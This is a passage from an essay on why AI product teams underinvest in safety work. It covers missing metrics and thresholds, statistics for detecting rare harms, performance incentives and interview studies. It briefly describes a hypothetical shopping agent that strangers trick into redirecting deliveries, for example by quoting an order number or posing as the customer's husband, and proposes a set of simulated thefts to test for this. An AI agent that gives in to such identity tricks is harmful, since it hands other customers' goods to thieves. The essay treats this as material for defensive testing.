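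The interviewees also explained why better metrics hadn't appeared. Product teams worked to short timelines and didn't consider metrics for long-term outcomes. Qualitative work got little priority because engineering teams often lacked the skills for it. Some practitioners resorted to arguing that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. A few organisations had already introduced metrics for evaluating such risks in their products.

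Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees through personal recommendations, and 21 of the 26 were based in the United States. The interviewees also had an interest in seeing their work recognised. The study is good evidence of what these specialists experienced in 2019, but it can't show how many product teams had no safety metric then or now.

Newer research shows that teams have many measures to choose from. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers on whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and avoiding harm. However, 46.4 per cent of the measures concerned fairness, and most assessed the model or its output rather than the whole system in use. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. For example,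 the HONEST score gives the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, but doesn't measure how that content affects the people who read it.

Most of these papers date from before September 2023, and they include measures that researchers proposed, even if no company adopted them. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe a persistent shortage of tools for evaluating chatbots. Practitioners struggle to use existing responsible AI toolkits to assess emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone. Standard fairness software is designed for models that sort cases into categories, but these practitioners want tools that evaluate a whole conversation.

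People also disagree about what counts as harm, so a safety score depends partly on who does the rating. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. One had built a benchmark for mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. He held repeated training sessions and several rounds of rating to bring their ratings closer together. Another developer thought that raters' disagreement often reflects real differences between communities, and that a benchmark should represent those differences instead of removing them.

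Li and colleagues' interviewees from industry didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Their companies relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and used the results to inform important decisions. Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent an industry, but their accounts suggest that some companies do a good deal of internal measurement that outsiders rarely see.

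### Numbers without thresholds

A measurement affects a release only if someone has decided what result would be unacceptable. Only 213 of Rismani and colleagues' 791 measures (26.9 per cent) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting them, and few of the source papers for those 213 discussed where to set a threshold. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees said that a bad score on a safety benchmark has no clear consequences.

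The same gap appears in at least one AI company's published safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company that scores each risk out of 64 before and after applying safeguards, but doesn't state the highest acceptable score after safeguards. Without that threshold, nobody can use a residual risk score of 20 to decide whether to release the model. The evaluation gave the company 6 per cent for its key control indicators.

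Safety thresholds are often missing because nobody with authority has chosen one. Rismani and colleagues point out that no general figure will suit everyone, because a sensible threshold depends on the product, its users and how much risk people will tolerate. Business targets have the same difficulty, yet the retailer's head of product chose a target for the closing rate without any scientific agreement on what the rate should be. She could choose a maximum failure rate for simulated thefts in the same way, and revise it later if it proved too strict.

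### How many customers a comparison needs

Even if the retailer learned of every theft, the count would be a poor guide to whether a new version of the agent was safer. Product teams usually compare versions with an A/B test, in which they randomly divide customers into two groups, called arms, give each arm a different version and compare the results.

The number of customers needed depends on two conventions. With 5 per cent significance, the test reports a difference 5 per cent of the time when none exists. With 80 per cent power, it detects a real difference of a chosen size 80 per cent of the time. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of customers in each arm is roughly

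n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average rate across the two arms and d is the difference to be detected. The difference between the two arms' results has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error. To meet both conventions, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). Solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

Suppose the agent closes 50 per cent of conversations and the team wants to detect a change of one percentage point. The formula gives 16 × 0.25/0.01², or 40,000 customers per arm. If 10,000 customers use the agent each day, the test takes eight days. Detecting Hanna's target of five percentage points takes only about 1,600 customers per arm, so she could have a result within a day.

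Now suppose strangers redirect one delivery in every 100,000 conversations, and a new version doubles this to two. The average rate is 0.000015 and the difference is 0.00001, so the test needs about 2.4 million customers per arm. At 10,000 customers a day across both arms, that takes 480 days. By then, the team would expect about 24 thefts with the old version and 48 with the new one.

Underreporting makes this worse. If the retailer hears about only a quarter of the thefts, the recorded rates fall to a quarter of their true values, and the number of customers needed rises fourfold to 9.6 million per arm. The test would then take more than five years.

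By the statistical rule of three, a team that sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that rate, n trials would still produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time. After 30,000 trial conversations without a theft, the upper limit is about 1 in 10,000, which at 10,000 conversations a day still allows an average of one theft a day.

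The team should still respond to individual thefts before it has statistics. By investigating a single stolen sofa, it may find that the agent treats an order number as proof of identity, and it can fix that at once. The calculations only concern whether, before moving on to the next version, the team can tell from a count of thefts that the last one made things worse.

### A smaller test built from risky inputs

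The team can test for theft without waiting for real attempts. Hanna could write 200 conversations in which a stranger tries to redirect someone else's delivery, for example by quoting an order number or claiming to be the customer's husband. She could then run them against the old and new versions in a copy of the system that can't dispatch real orders. If the old version fails in 10 per cent of cases and the new one in 20 per cent, the average rate is 0.15 and the difference is 0.1. The formula then gives 204 cases per version, so about 200 each are enough.

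A test made up of conversations written to cause trouble can be small because it leaves out the harmless ones. Detecting a doubling of a low failure rate p takes about 24/p cases. The team would therefore need about 2.4 million ordinary customer conversations, where p is 1 in 100,000, but only about 240 conversations written to cause trouble, where p is 1 in 10.

The test doesn't measure how often thefts will really happen. If one conversation in 10,000 comes from a thief and the agent gives in to 10 per cent of thieves, there is one theft per 100,000 conversations. If the agent gives in to 20 per cent, there are two. But Hanna doesn't know how many of the retailer's customers are thieves, or whether her invented thieves behave like real ones. She can tell the head of product that the new version resists these tricks less well than the old one, but not how many sofas the retailer will lose.

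At the retailer, the safety metric is missing largely because nobody had the job of building a test. This explanation works best where anyone can recognise a failure, such as a changed delivery address. It works less well for emotional manipulation, where raters may disagree about each case, and for attacks nobody has thought of. Tests also need upkeep. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees considers a test question valid only until he shares it, because models soon learn published questions from their training data. He was the only one of the five who updated his benchmark regularly. The retailer could keep its 200 conversations private, but somebody would have to add new tricks as thieves invent them. The test may also become less informative once people are rewarded for passing it.

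### When only one side has a number

Suppose Hanna asks to delay the launch of automatic refunds by a week to add an identity check. The head of product has trial figures showing that the check would lower the closing rate by one percentage point. Hanna can say only that someone might steal a sofa. When the head of product asks how likely that is, Hanna doesn't know, and the launch goes ahead.

A launch can go ahead despite a safety concern even when the head of product cares about customers. Three conditions are enough: the launch proceeds unless someone gives a good enough reason to stop it, the people deciding give more weight to measured effects than to judgement, and they have measured what the company would lose by delaying but not the harm the product might do. Whoever wants the delay then has to demonstrate, usually within a few days, a danger that the company has no means of measuring.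 OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2025, when some testers felt uneasy about an update to its GPT-4o model whose figures looked good.

The interview studies fit this account. Rakova and colleagues report that research and product teams struggled to justify responsible AI work when it competed with priorities that better matched existing incentives and metrics. Interviewees also said that others saw the effects of their work as "diffuse and hard to identify". In several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, leaders pushed back when such work would cost money or delay a launch.

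Another possible explanation for these findings is that leaders care more about revenue than safety. In that case, Hanna's test results would change little, because the head of product would find a reason to launch anyway. Interviews about people's general experience can't separate the two explanations; researchers would have to compare decisions by similar teams with and without a safety metric. Both explanations are probably partly true, and a metric is most likely to matter to an undecided manager.

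A company could instead put the burden of proof on whoever wants the launch. The air services described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* come close to this, since most of them carefully monitor changes to their systems and often require several weeks of simulation without an incident before using them. For rare harms, however, the side that wants to launch has the same statistical problem, and when neither side can prove its case, the one with the burden of proof usually loses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that thefts occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, the head of product would need about 300,000 trials without a theft. If the retailer demanded that for every new feature, it would hold back many harmless ones, and customers would wait longer for refunds.

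Hanna's 200 conversations would make the discussion between the two sides more equal, because the head of product could weigh one percentage point of the closing rate against an agent that gives in to one in five simulated thieves.

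## Why performance incentives can make safety work a personal cost

If Hanna asks for a week's delay to build an identity check, the head of product weighs the retailer's interests. Hanna also has her own interests to consider, because in a few months her manager will rate her against her goals for refunds and the closing rate. A company can penalise her for safety work in three ways.

She may get no credit for the safety work. If she writes her 200 simulated thefts in a quiet fortnight and still meets both goals, her rating is the same as if she hadn't written them. She has lost only the effort, but she has also learned that this kind of work doesn't improve her rating.

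The work may also take time from tasks that do earn credit. If she spends three days on the simulated thefts and refunds launch late, her rating falls, even if everyone at the company approves of what she did.

Hanna's manager may mark her down for raising a safety problem. She reports that the agent gives sofas to strangers, the launch slips, and at review time her manager calls her an obstacle. *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A* (Skaggs, Manz and colleagues, 2018) describes organisations that undermine themselves by punishing the behaviour they most want. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve their processes. In every one, engineers kept quiet about serious design problems because they feared retribution from managers. At one company, engineers called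 the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would come out first and give him time to catch up.

Removing one of these penalties may leave the others in place. Hanna's manager could set aside three days for testing, so that it no longer threatens her goals, and still resent her for finding a problem.

### The argument and its best-known version

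The claim that incentives reduce safety work has four premises:

1. Ratings follow measured output.
2. Safety work displaces measured output.
3. The person who does safety work gets no credit for its benefit.
4. People respond to ratings.

If all four are true, an engineer can expect a worse rating for doing safety work, and will do less of it than she would if nobody rated her. This can happen even if nobody is callous and no manager punishes bad news. In a lecture reported by MIT Sloan, the economist Bengt Holmström mentioned the Gulf oil spill as a case where excessive output incentives may have led to safety compromises. He added that the employees weren't evil, but felt they had to deliver somehow to keep their jobs because their companies expected so much of them.

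Managers have had a name for this general pattern since 1975, when Kerr published the first version of *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. The updated article (Kerr, 1995) collects examples of organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward publications.

One of his examples is similar to Hanna's refunds. A health insurer judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the insurer paid them too little but usually kept quiet when it paid too much, so an agent that paid refunds to thieves would also do very well by this measure. Writing to a doctor to clarify a claim took time, and the company also tracked the share of claims that staff paid within two days, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it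 out!"

Kerr suggests four causes. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and they overvalue the parts of a job that are easiest to see. Some are hypocrites who are already getting the behaviour they want. Others put morality or fairness ahead of efficiency. The first two causes are enough to explain the retailer. Hypocrisy would fit a company that publishes safety principles but privately prefers speed.

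Kerr chose his examples because they fit his argument, so they can't show how often reward systems go wrong. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, dispute that such systems are foolish. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may have good reason to reward one and hope for the other. On this view, a retailer might knowingly reward launches because it trusts its engineers' consciences to take care of safety. That could work only if conscience is strong enough to compete with the reward.

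### What managers can see

Managers write the ratings and don't have to follow the numbers, so a good manager who knows that Hanna spent three days on stolen sofas can give her credit for it.

But managers have incentives too. Kent Beck, a software engineer who used to work at Facebook, writes that a manager whose whole team has done well can't easily say so when managers compare their ratings, because colleagues will think her too soft. Beck also thinks managers favour people who are simple to review. He grew to hate the question "Is that OKR work?" (OKRs, or "objectives and key results", are a common format for company goals). He advises engineers to measure before and after their work, so that their managers have an easy story to tell. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it suggests that a manager who wants to reward unmeasured work has to risk some of her own credibility.

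A manager also has to know that the work took place. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that needs another six hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and four by dropping training, experiments and process improvement. Their manager doesn't see that they have dropped this work, so she attributes all six hours to harder work, three times the true amount. She concludes that her staff had been slacking and is likely to apply more pressure next time.

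Safety testing is just as easy to drop unnoticed, because a manager who never saw Hanna's simulated thefts won't miss them when they stop. Discretion therefore helps most in a small team whose manager follows the work closely, and least where the rating depends on people who have read only a few lines about what was done.

### Safety as part of a good product

The second premise looks wrong to anyone who thinks of safety as part of quality. A refund feature that pays thieves doesn't work properly, so adding an identity check is feature work. And if Hanna prevents a problem now, nobody has to repair it later.

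Repenning and Sterman make a similar case for process improvement. An hour spent improving the process can make every later hour more productive, while an hour of ordinary work adds only that hour's output. In their simulations, a team that moves time into improvement produces less at first and then permanently more, while a team that moves time out of improvement produces more at first and then declines.

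The gain from improving a process often comes late. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for simple processes, such as the yield of machines in a workshop, and at several years or more for complex ones, such as product development. Hanna may get her half-year rating before her identity check saves anyone any work, and the saving may appear in a colleague's results. People who have to meet a target soon will often accept more problems later. At a car company in the study, team leaders with a daily quota of parts kept a faulty production line running even when a fifth of its output was unusable, because stopping to fix it would have made them miss the quota.

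Quality also tends to mean quality for the user. A late refund annoys the customer who is talking to the agent, so Hanna can raise the closing rate by fixing the delay. A refund to the wrong person satisfies the user but harms someone outside the conversation. Safety work displaces measured output mainly in cases like the second, where the harm doesn't lower the metric.

### Credit for prevention and blame for harm

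The title of Repenning and Sterman's article comes from an engineer at a car company, who told them, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened." Most of the organisations they studied rewarded people for rescuing projects at the last minute rather than for work that would have made the rescue unnecessary. One project leader said he owed his career to delivering under duress. People who rise this way tend to promote others like themselves, so a company's senior managers may eventually have little experience of being rewarded for prevention.

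An engineer may still want to prevent harm to avoid blame. If strangers steal enough sofas, executives will ask who built the agent. Kerr's example of doctors shows that blame can be a powerful incentive. A doctor who tells a sick patient that he is well risks guilt, embarrassment and a malpractice suit, while one who tells a healthy patient that he is sick risks much less and may earn more. According to Kerr, doctors therefore accept many mistaken diagnoses of illness to avoid missing a real illness.

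That works, arguably too well, because a lawyer can trace the missed diagnosis to one named doctor. Responsibility for a software failure is harder to assign because several people wrote the agent's code, and the harm may surface a year later, when Hanna may work somewhere else.

Suppose leaving out the identity check creates a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident, and Hanna has a one-in-four chance of taking the blame if one happens. Her overall risk of blame is then 0.5 per cent. If building the check would certainly cost her $2,000 of her bonus, blame would have to cost her more than $400,000 for building it to be in her interest. The calculation is different for an executive whose name is on the product, or for a named safety owner, because they would face most of the blame.

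Fear of blame also gives people a reason to avoid looking for problems. If Hanna tests the agent, records a weakness and then can't get the launch delayed, her notes will show that she knew about it. The engineers in the "liars' club" hid defects out of fear, which delayed the repairs.

### Conscience and the size of the reward

Many engineers would do safety work even if it hurt their ratings, because they care about customers or think it is part of being a professional. Kerr accepts that some employees will do their jobs well without any formal reward, but says that the organisation is then "only a fortunate bystander". His reply is about who deserves credit for good behaviour, not how many such employees a company has. If a company has enough of them, the fourth premise fails.

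Small rewards may also have little effect. Beck asks why anyone should care about a rating if almost nobody gets fired and the best one brings a 5 per cent raise instead of 2 per cent. An insurer Kerr describes gave outstanding employees a 5 per cent raise, nearly everyone else 4 per cent, and people guilty of gross negligence 3 per cent. Many employees didn't try for the extra 1 per cent. But anyone with three absences or late arrivals in six months lost the entire raise, and employees responded by turning up.

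So the fourth premise depends on how strongly a company's performance ratings affect its employees. It can hold even if they care about more than money. A conscientious engineer who would have spent three days on simulated thefts may spend one and feel that she has done what she could. Beck thinks that doing what is right for customers takes courage when it would hurt one's own review, and that such courage is understandably rare.

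### The multitask problem

A company can't easily reward work that it can't measure, which makes it hard to correct Kerr's folly by rewarding the behaviour the company wants. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel Prize lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, thinks Kerr's article could have served as a warning to companies but finds it "rather thin" on alternatives.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer hires a worker who divides her attention between several tasks. The employer can't see how she divides it and sees only imperfect signs of the results. She earns a fixed wage plus a commission on each result the employer can measure. She divides her attention in the way that suits her best, given her pay, the effort involved and her dislike of uncertain income.

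One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test didn't measure.

In the simplest version of the model, an hour on one task takes the worker as much effort as an hour on another. She will therefore put all her paid effort into the task with the higher commission, and will split it between two tasks only if their commissions are equal. The employer can't pay a commission on a task it can't measure, so if it wants both that task and a measured one done, the commission on the measured task must also be zero.

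A worker on a fixed wage still works, because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people are happy to work up to a certain limit without extra pay. Within that limit, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she is willing to follow her employer's wishes. They apply this to a builder whose client can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes. If a job done without care is worthless, any bonus for punctuality leads him to focus only on speed, so a fixed fee is the best contract.

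Real tasks usually compete less strictly, and then some commission may be worthwhile. With measured feature work as task 1 and unmeasured safety work as task 2, the best commission on feature work, provided that the worker does some of each, is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more attention to each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder for the worker as she gives it more attention, and C₁₂ measures how much harder one task gets as she gives more attention to the other. C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of safety attention that an extra unit of feature attention drives out. The top of the fraction is the value of the extra feature work minus the value of the safety work it drives out. The bottom reduces the commission further if the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measurement is unreliable (σ²).

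If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so a reward for features also encourages safety. This might be true for Hanna if she tests the refund code while it is still fresh in her mind. Under the formula, the objection that safety is part of quality holds only if feature work makes safety work easier for Hanna. It isn't enough that a safe refund feature is worth more to the retailer than an unsafe one.

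Holmström and Milgrom cite some evidence that companies behave this way. Among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring individual salespeople's results best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of any extra sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. These comparisons fit the theory, but the two kinds of seller or restaurant may also differ in other ways.

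Holmström's view hardened over the next 25 years. In his Nobel lecture, he argues that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. He cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

A company may find it hard to change these incentives on its own. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole use a theoretical model to show that competition for talented staff drives up performance pay, which moves effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. If the retailer stops rewarding launches, an engineer who is very good at them may leave for a company that still rewards them.

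Employers can also influence behaviour by means other than pay. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the research on accounting and control for treating measurement and pay as sufficient and neglecting the other methods companies use. Holmström and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making competing activities less attractive. For example, many offices ban personal phone calls during working hours, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of the working day. Holmström and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is difficult to measure.

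Holmström and Milgrom also find that an employer can do better by giving the most easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, to one worker and the rest to another. The retailer could hire a safety tester whose pay doesn't depend on launches. But they warn that employers can't separate tasks as freely as their model assumes. A tester could find the weakness in the address change, but Hanna would still decide how the agent looks up orders.

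### A 40-hour week in numbers

Suppose Hanna works 40 hours a week, and each hour she spends on features is worth $100 to the retailer. If she does no safety work, the retailer can expect harm from that week's features to cost it $8,000. With s hours of safety work, the expected loss falls to $8,000 × exp(−s/5), so each hour helps less than the one before. The retailer's net gain for the week is

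100(40 − s) − 8,000 exp(−s/5)

The first hour of safety work reduces the expected loss by about $1,450 and displaces $100 of feature work. The fourteenth reduces it by about $108 and the fifteenth by about $88. The best number of hours, s, is where a little more safety work saves exactly what it costs, so 1,600 exp(−s/5) = 100. This gives s = 5 ln 16, or about 13.9 hours, and a net gain of about $2,110.

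Hanna chooses her hours to get the best rating. Suppose for now that she receives the same credit for every hour of a given kind, and has no personal concern for safety. The outcome depends on the retailer's rules:

| Rule | Safety hours Hanna chooses | Retailer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for feature hours only | 0 | −$4,000 |
| Slightly more credit for safety hours than for feature hours | 40 | About zero |
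| Credit for feature hours, with 14 hours of safety work required | 14 | About $2,110 |

A simple bonus fails because it gives Hanna no reason to stop partway. If a feature hour earns her a points and a safety hour b points, then spending s hours of a 40-hour week on safety earns her 40a + (b − a)s. Each hour she moves to safety changes her total by the same amount, so she does best with no safety work if b is smaller than a, and with only safety work if b is larger. Changing the size of the bonus can move her from one extreme to the other but can't make her prefer 13.9 hours. If a and b are equal, she doesn't mind how she divides her week and may do whatever her manager asks, as she would on a fixed wage. But if she suspected even slightly that launches count for more, she would go back to doing no safety work.

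A required step sets a minimum amount of safety work but doesn't change the incentive to spend the rest of the week on features. Hanna does her 14 hours and then returns to features, the only work she gets credit for. The retailer doesn't need to know the exact ideal number of hours, because any requirement between 10 and 20 would give it a net gain of at least $1,850.

### When the assumptions change

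A more complicated bonus could work as well as the required step. The retailer could give Hanna generous credit for the first 14 hours of safety work and none after that, which amounts to a requirement. It could instead credit her for the reduction in expected loss, and she would choose 13.9 hours herself. But this second bonus would require the retailer to know how much harm each hour prevents, and few teams have a safety metric that good.

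In the example, even moderate personal concern for safety recovers most of what the bad incentive would have cost the retailer. Suppose a feature hour brings Hanna credit worth $100 to her, and she minds each dollar of the retailer's expected loss as much as w dollars of lost credit. She will do 5 ln(16w) hours of safety work, or none if w is less than one-sixteenth. If she cares a quarter as much about the retailer's losses as about her own credit (w = 0.25), she does about 6.9 hours without being required to, and the retailer has a net gain of about $1,310 instead of a loss of $4,000.

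The strength of the feature incentive still matters. If the retailer doubles the credit for features, the same Hanna cuts her safety work to about 3.5 hours. If it reduces the credit to a quarter of the original, she does the ideal 13.9 hours, even though nobody measures or rewards her safety work. Here a weak incentive works better than a strong one, as Holmström and Milgrom found. It also works better than no incentive, because with no credit for features she would spend the whole week on safety. But the example assumes that she works 40 hours whatever the credit. If weaker incentives made her work less, the retailer would have to weigh the lost features against the thefts it avoided.

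The calculation also counts only the retailer's losses. If the harm costs customers another $8,000 that the retailer never has to pay, about 17.3 hours of safety work would be best for everyone together, but a retailer that considers only its own interests would still require 14.

Finally, a manager has to be able to tell whether Hanna has done the required work. She could record 14 hours of safety testing but spend them on easy tests or on features. A safety bonus has the same weakness and gives her a stronger reason to exaggerate. The retailer could instead require results that a colleague can check, such as those from the 200 simulated thefts, but it would still have to give her time to produce them.

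Repenning and Sterman describe a company that spent millions on a new product development process with review gates and compulsory project-management software. The company also launched many new projects at once because it expected the process to make engineers more productive. The engineers had to learn and follow the process on top of their normal work, and some worked from seven in the morning until eight at night. To meet their deadlines, they cut corners while appearing to comply. Managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. One engineer thought the new process was good and hoped to work someday on a project that used it. Hanna would be in the same position if her manager required 14 hours of safety work a week but still set feature goals that took 40 hours, because she would have to work 54 hours to do both.

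## What studies of AI companies find about ratings, promotion and safety work

Hanna's rating rules are fictional, and real companies seldom publish theirs. Outsiders learn how AI companies rate people who do safety work mainly from interviews. Their knowledge therefore depends heavily on whom researchers managed to interview and whether those people could see how managers decided ratings.

### Specialists without authority

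*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied people whom technology companies had hired to make AI more responsible. The researchers spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on responsible AI, at companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Four worked in machine learning without that focus. The study is now a historical record of large companies around the time ChatGPT came out, and many of its examples concern fairness.

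Ali and colleagues call these specialists "ethics entrepreneurs", because they couldn't order changes and had to persuade people one at a time. Most product teams were friendly until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Company leaders set those dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money. A specialist who wanted new labels for a dataset might have to persuade a product manager to pay for them from the project's budget. Sam, who had left a large company, remembered teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch," but no antagonism. (All the interviewees' names are pseudonyms.)

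Teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model and shortly before they meant to release it. Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them while the product was still an idea. How much measured output safety work displaces therefore seems to depend on timing, so a company that schedules the work early may reduce the harm to people's ratings without changing how it rates anyone.

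The specialists also had trouble with metrics. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said that quarterly goals such as revenue or monthly users get in the way of doing a good job, however much people want to do one. Early on, somebody had told him that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric related to ethics. Dave also often met product teams who feared that a fairness fix would make their model less accurate, but he didn't find that this happened in practice.

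James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on user engagement. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its products alone than by adding friction to make them safer. He saw no such evidence while he was there, and without it the company kept making changes that raised engagement. Hanna has the same problem when the head of product asks how likely a theft is.

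When specialists recommended software for testing fairness, engineers wanted a target. One participant recalled them asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer or legal standard. An engineer whose other work comes with targets needs a number before she can plan the fairness work, finish it or claim credit for it, so even an engineer willing to do more than the minimum would ask for one.

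Frequent reorganisations made this harder. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what colleagues had already tried. Specialists who relied on personal relationships had to build new ones when teams changed. Reorganisations probably also make informal credit less likely, because a new manager can't vouch for work she never saw.

Without a formal process, individuals bore the risk of objecting. Sam said that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one to discover a problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Interviewees thought the pressure was often heavier on people from marginalised groups, who also tended to be the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google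 made headlines.

Ali and colleagues conclude that companies were likely to evaluate people on their contribution to North Star metrics, so someone who stalled a product over an ethical concern put her promotion at risk. This is plausible, but they inferred it from how the companies set priorities, using interviews and observation rather than ratings or promotion records. Most of their evidence about engineers' incentives comes from specialists who were trying to influence engineers, and few interviewees were ordinary developers like Hanna.

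The exceptions are not very reassuring. Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

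Later research confirms that companies put launches first. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people were still complaining in 2024 and 2025 that responsible AI got lower priority than other development work. There is much less later evidence on reorganisations.

### Asking product managers

The specialists thought of product managers as the people with power. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) sought product managers' own views in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80 per cent of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in several countries through Prolific. All participants had to be using generative AI in their work or building it into products. Only about half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing.

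One interviewee, Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae wanted a promotion but couldn't get one without shipping a product, and thought it disastrous for a company to stop people from shipping without telling them how to move forward. The survey didn't test whether promotion generally depends on shipping. Other interviewees described a broader conflict between short-term results that a company can measure and long-term aims such as preventing harm.

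In the survey, 37 per cent of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, 46 per cent lacked resources or tools, and 77 per cent said it wasn't clear what responsibility looked like. Missing instructions were a more common problem for these respondents than missing rewards, which fits the claim that people improvise when they lack instructions better than the claim about ratings. The figures need caution because 27 per cent also reported none of the listed problems. That and the 77 per cent add up to more than 100, so either some people ticked both answers or one of the figures is wrong.

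Smith and colleagues then tested which conditions at work went with which practices, allowing for the size of the company and its industry:

| Practice | Respondents who reported it | Statistically significant link with clear incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% | No |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% | Yes |
| Asking about the data or model | 38.3% | Yes |
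| Building in transparency, such as documentation | 30.7% | No |
| Using methods to explain the model | 30.4% | Yes |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% | Yes |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% | Yes |
| Adversarial testing or red-teaming | 14.2% | Yes |

They interpret the pattern as a difference in the effort and resources each task requires. A product manager can read a supplier's privacy terms without asking anyone, but an audit takes staff, tools and a manager's approval. On this interpretation, people do easy safety work whether or not their employer rewards it, but do more demanding work mostly when it is rewarded. The multitask problem gives reason to expect a similar pattern, since easy safety work takes little attention away from measured tasks.

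For the six practices significantly linked to clear incentives, the odds ratios ranged from 1.87 to 4.14. Smith and colleagues describe such ratios as multiplying the likelihood of a practice, which exaggerates the effect. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20 per cent of people without clear incentives carry out audits, their odds are 0.25. With an odds ratio of 4.14, the odds for people with clear incentives are about 1.04, a probability of 51 per cent. They are then about two and a half times as likely to carry out audits, not four times.

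The two practices not significantly linked to incentives both had an odds ratio of 1.55, so incentives may have encouraged them too, but by too little for a survey of 303 people to detect reliably. The links also don't show that incentives caused any of the practices, since a company that cares about responsible AI may both reward audits and fund them. The same is true of leadership commitment, written principles and policies, which were linked to all eight practices.

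The interviews give reason to doubt that a sensible manager will correct the incentives. The specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed believed that product managers decided what happened. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set by more senior people, and some assumed that another team had dealt with safety. One, Peter, trusted that colleagues had already approved the tools he used. A manager who thinks safety is somebody else's decision is unlikely to defend an engineer's safety work when managers compare ratings.

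Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation among its employees and partners. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through earlier participants may have attracted people with an unusual interest in responsible AI. If so, the average product manager may care less about such work than the people interviewed. They may also be less bothered by the lack of rewards for it, since someone who never tries to do the work won't miss being rewarded.

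### Meta's change of reviewer

A company's incentives matter more when the people subject to them can approve their own releases. Internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) suggest that Meta was moving toward such an arrangement. For years, human reviewers at Meta had checked new features for risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. According to the documents, the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments.

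*Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a copy of the story from the local station The Public's Radio, adds that risk assessors previously had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new system, engineers can make their own judgements about risk. People still review some projects, for instance if the risks are new or a team asks for advice, but human review is no longer the default.

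Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR in 2025 that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts. He said that privacy is "not what they are primarily evaluated on" and not what their incentives lead them to prioritise. Krieger could speak from experience only about how Meta rated staff before he left, and he gave no figures for how much privacy work counted.

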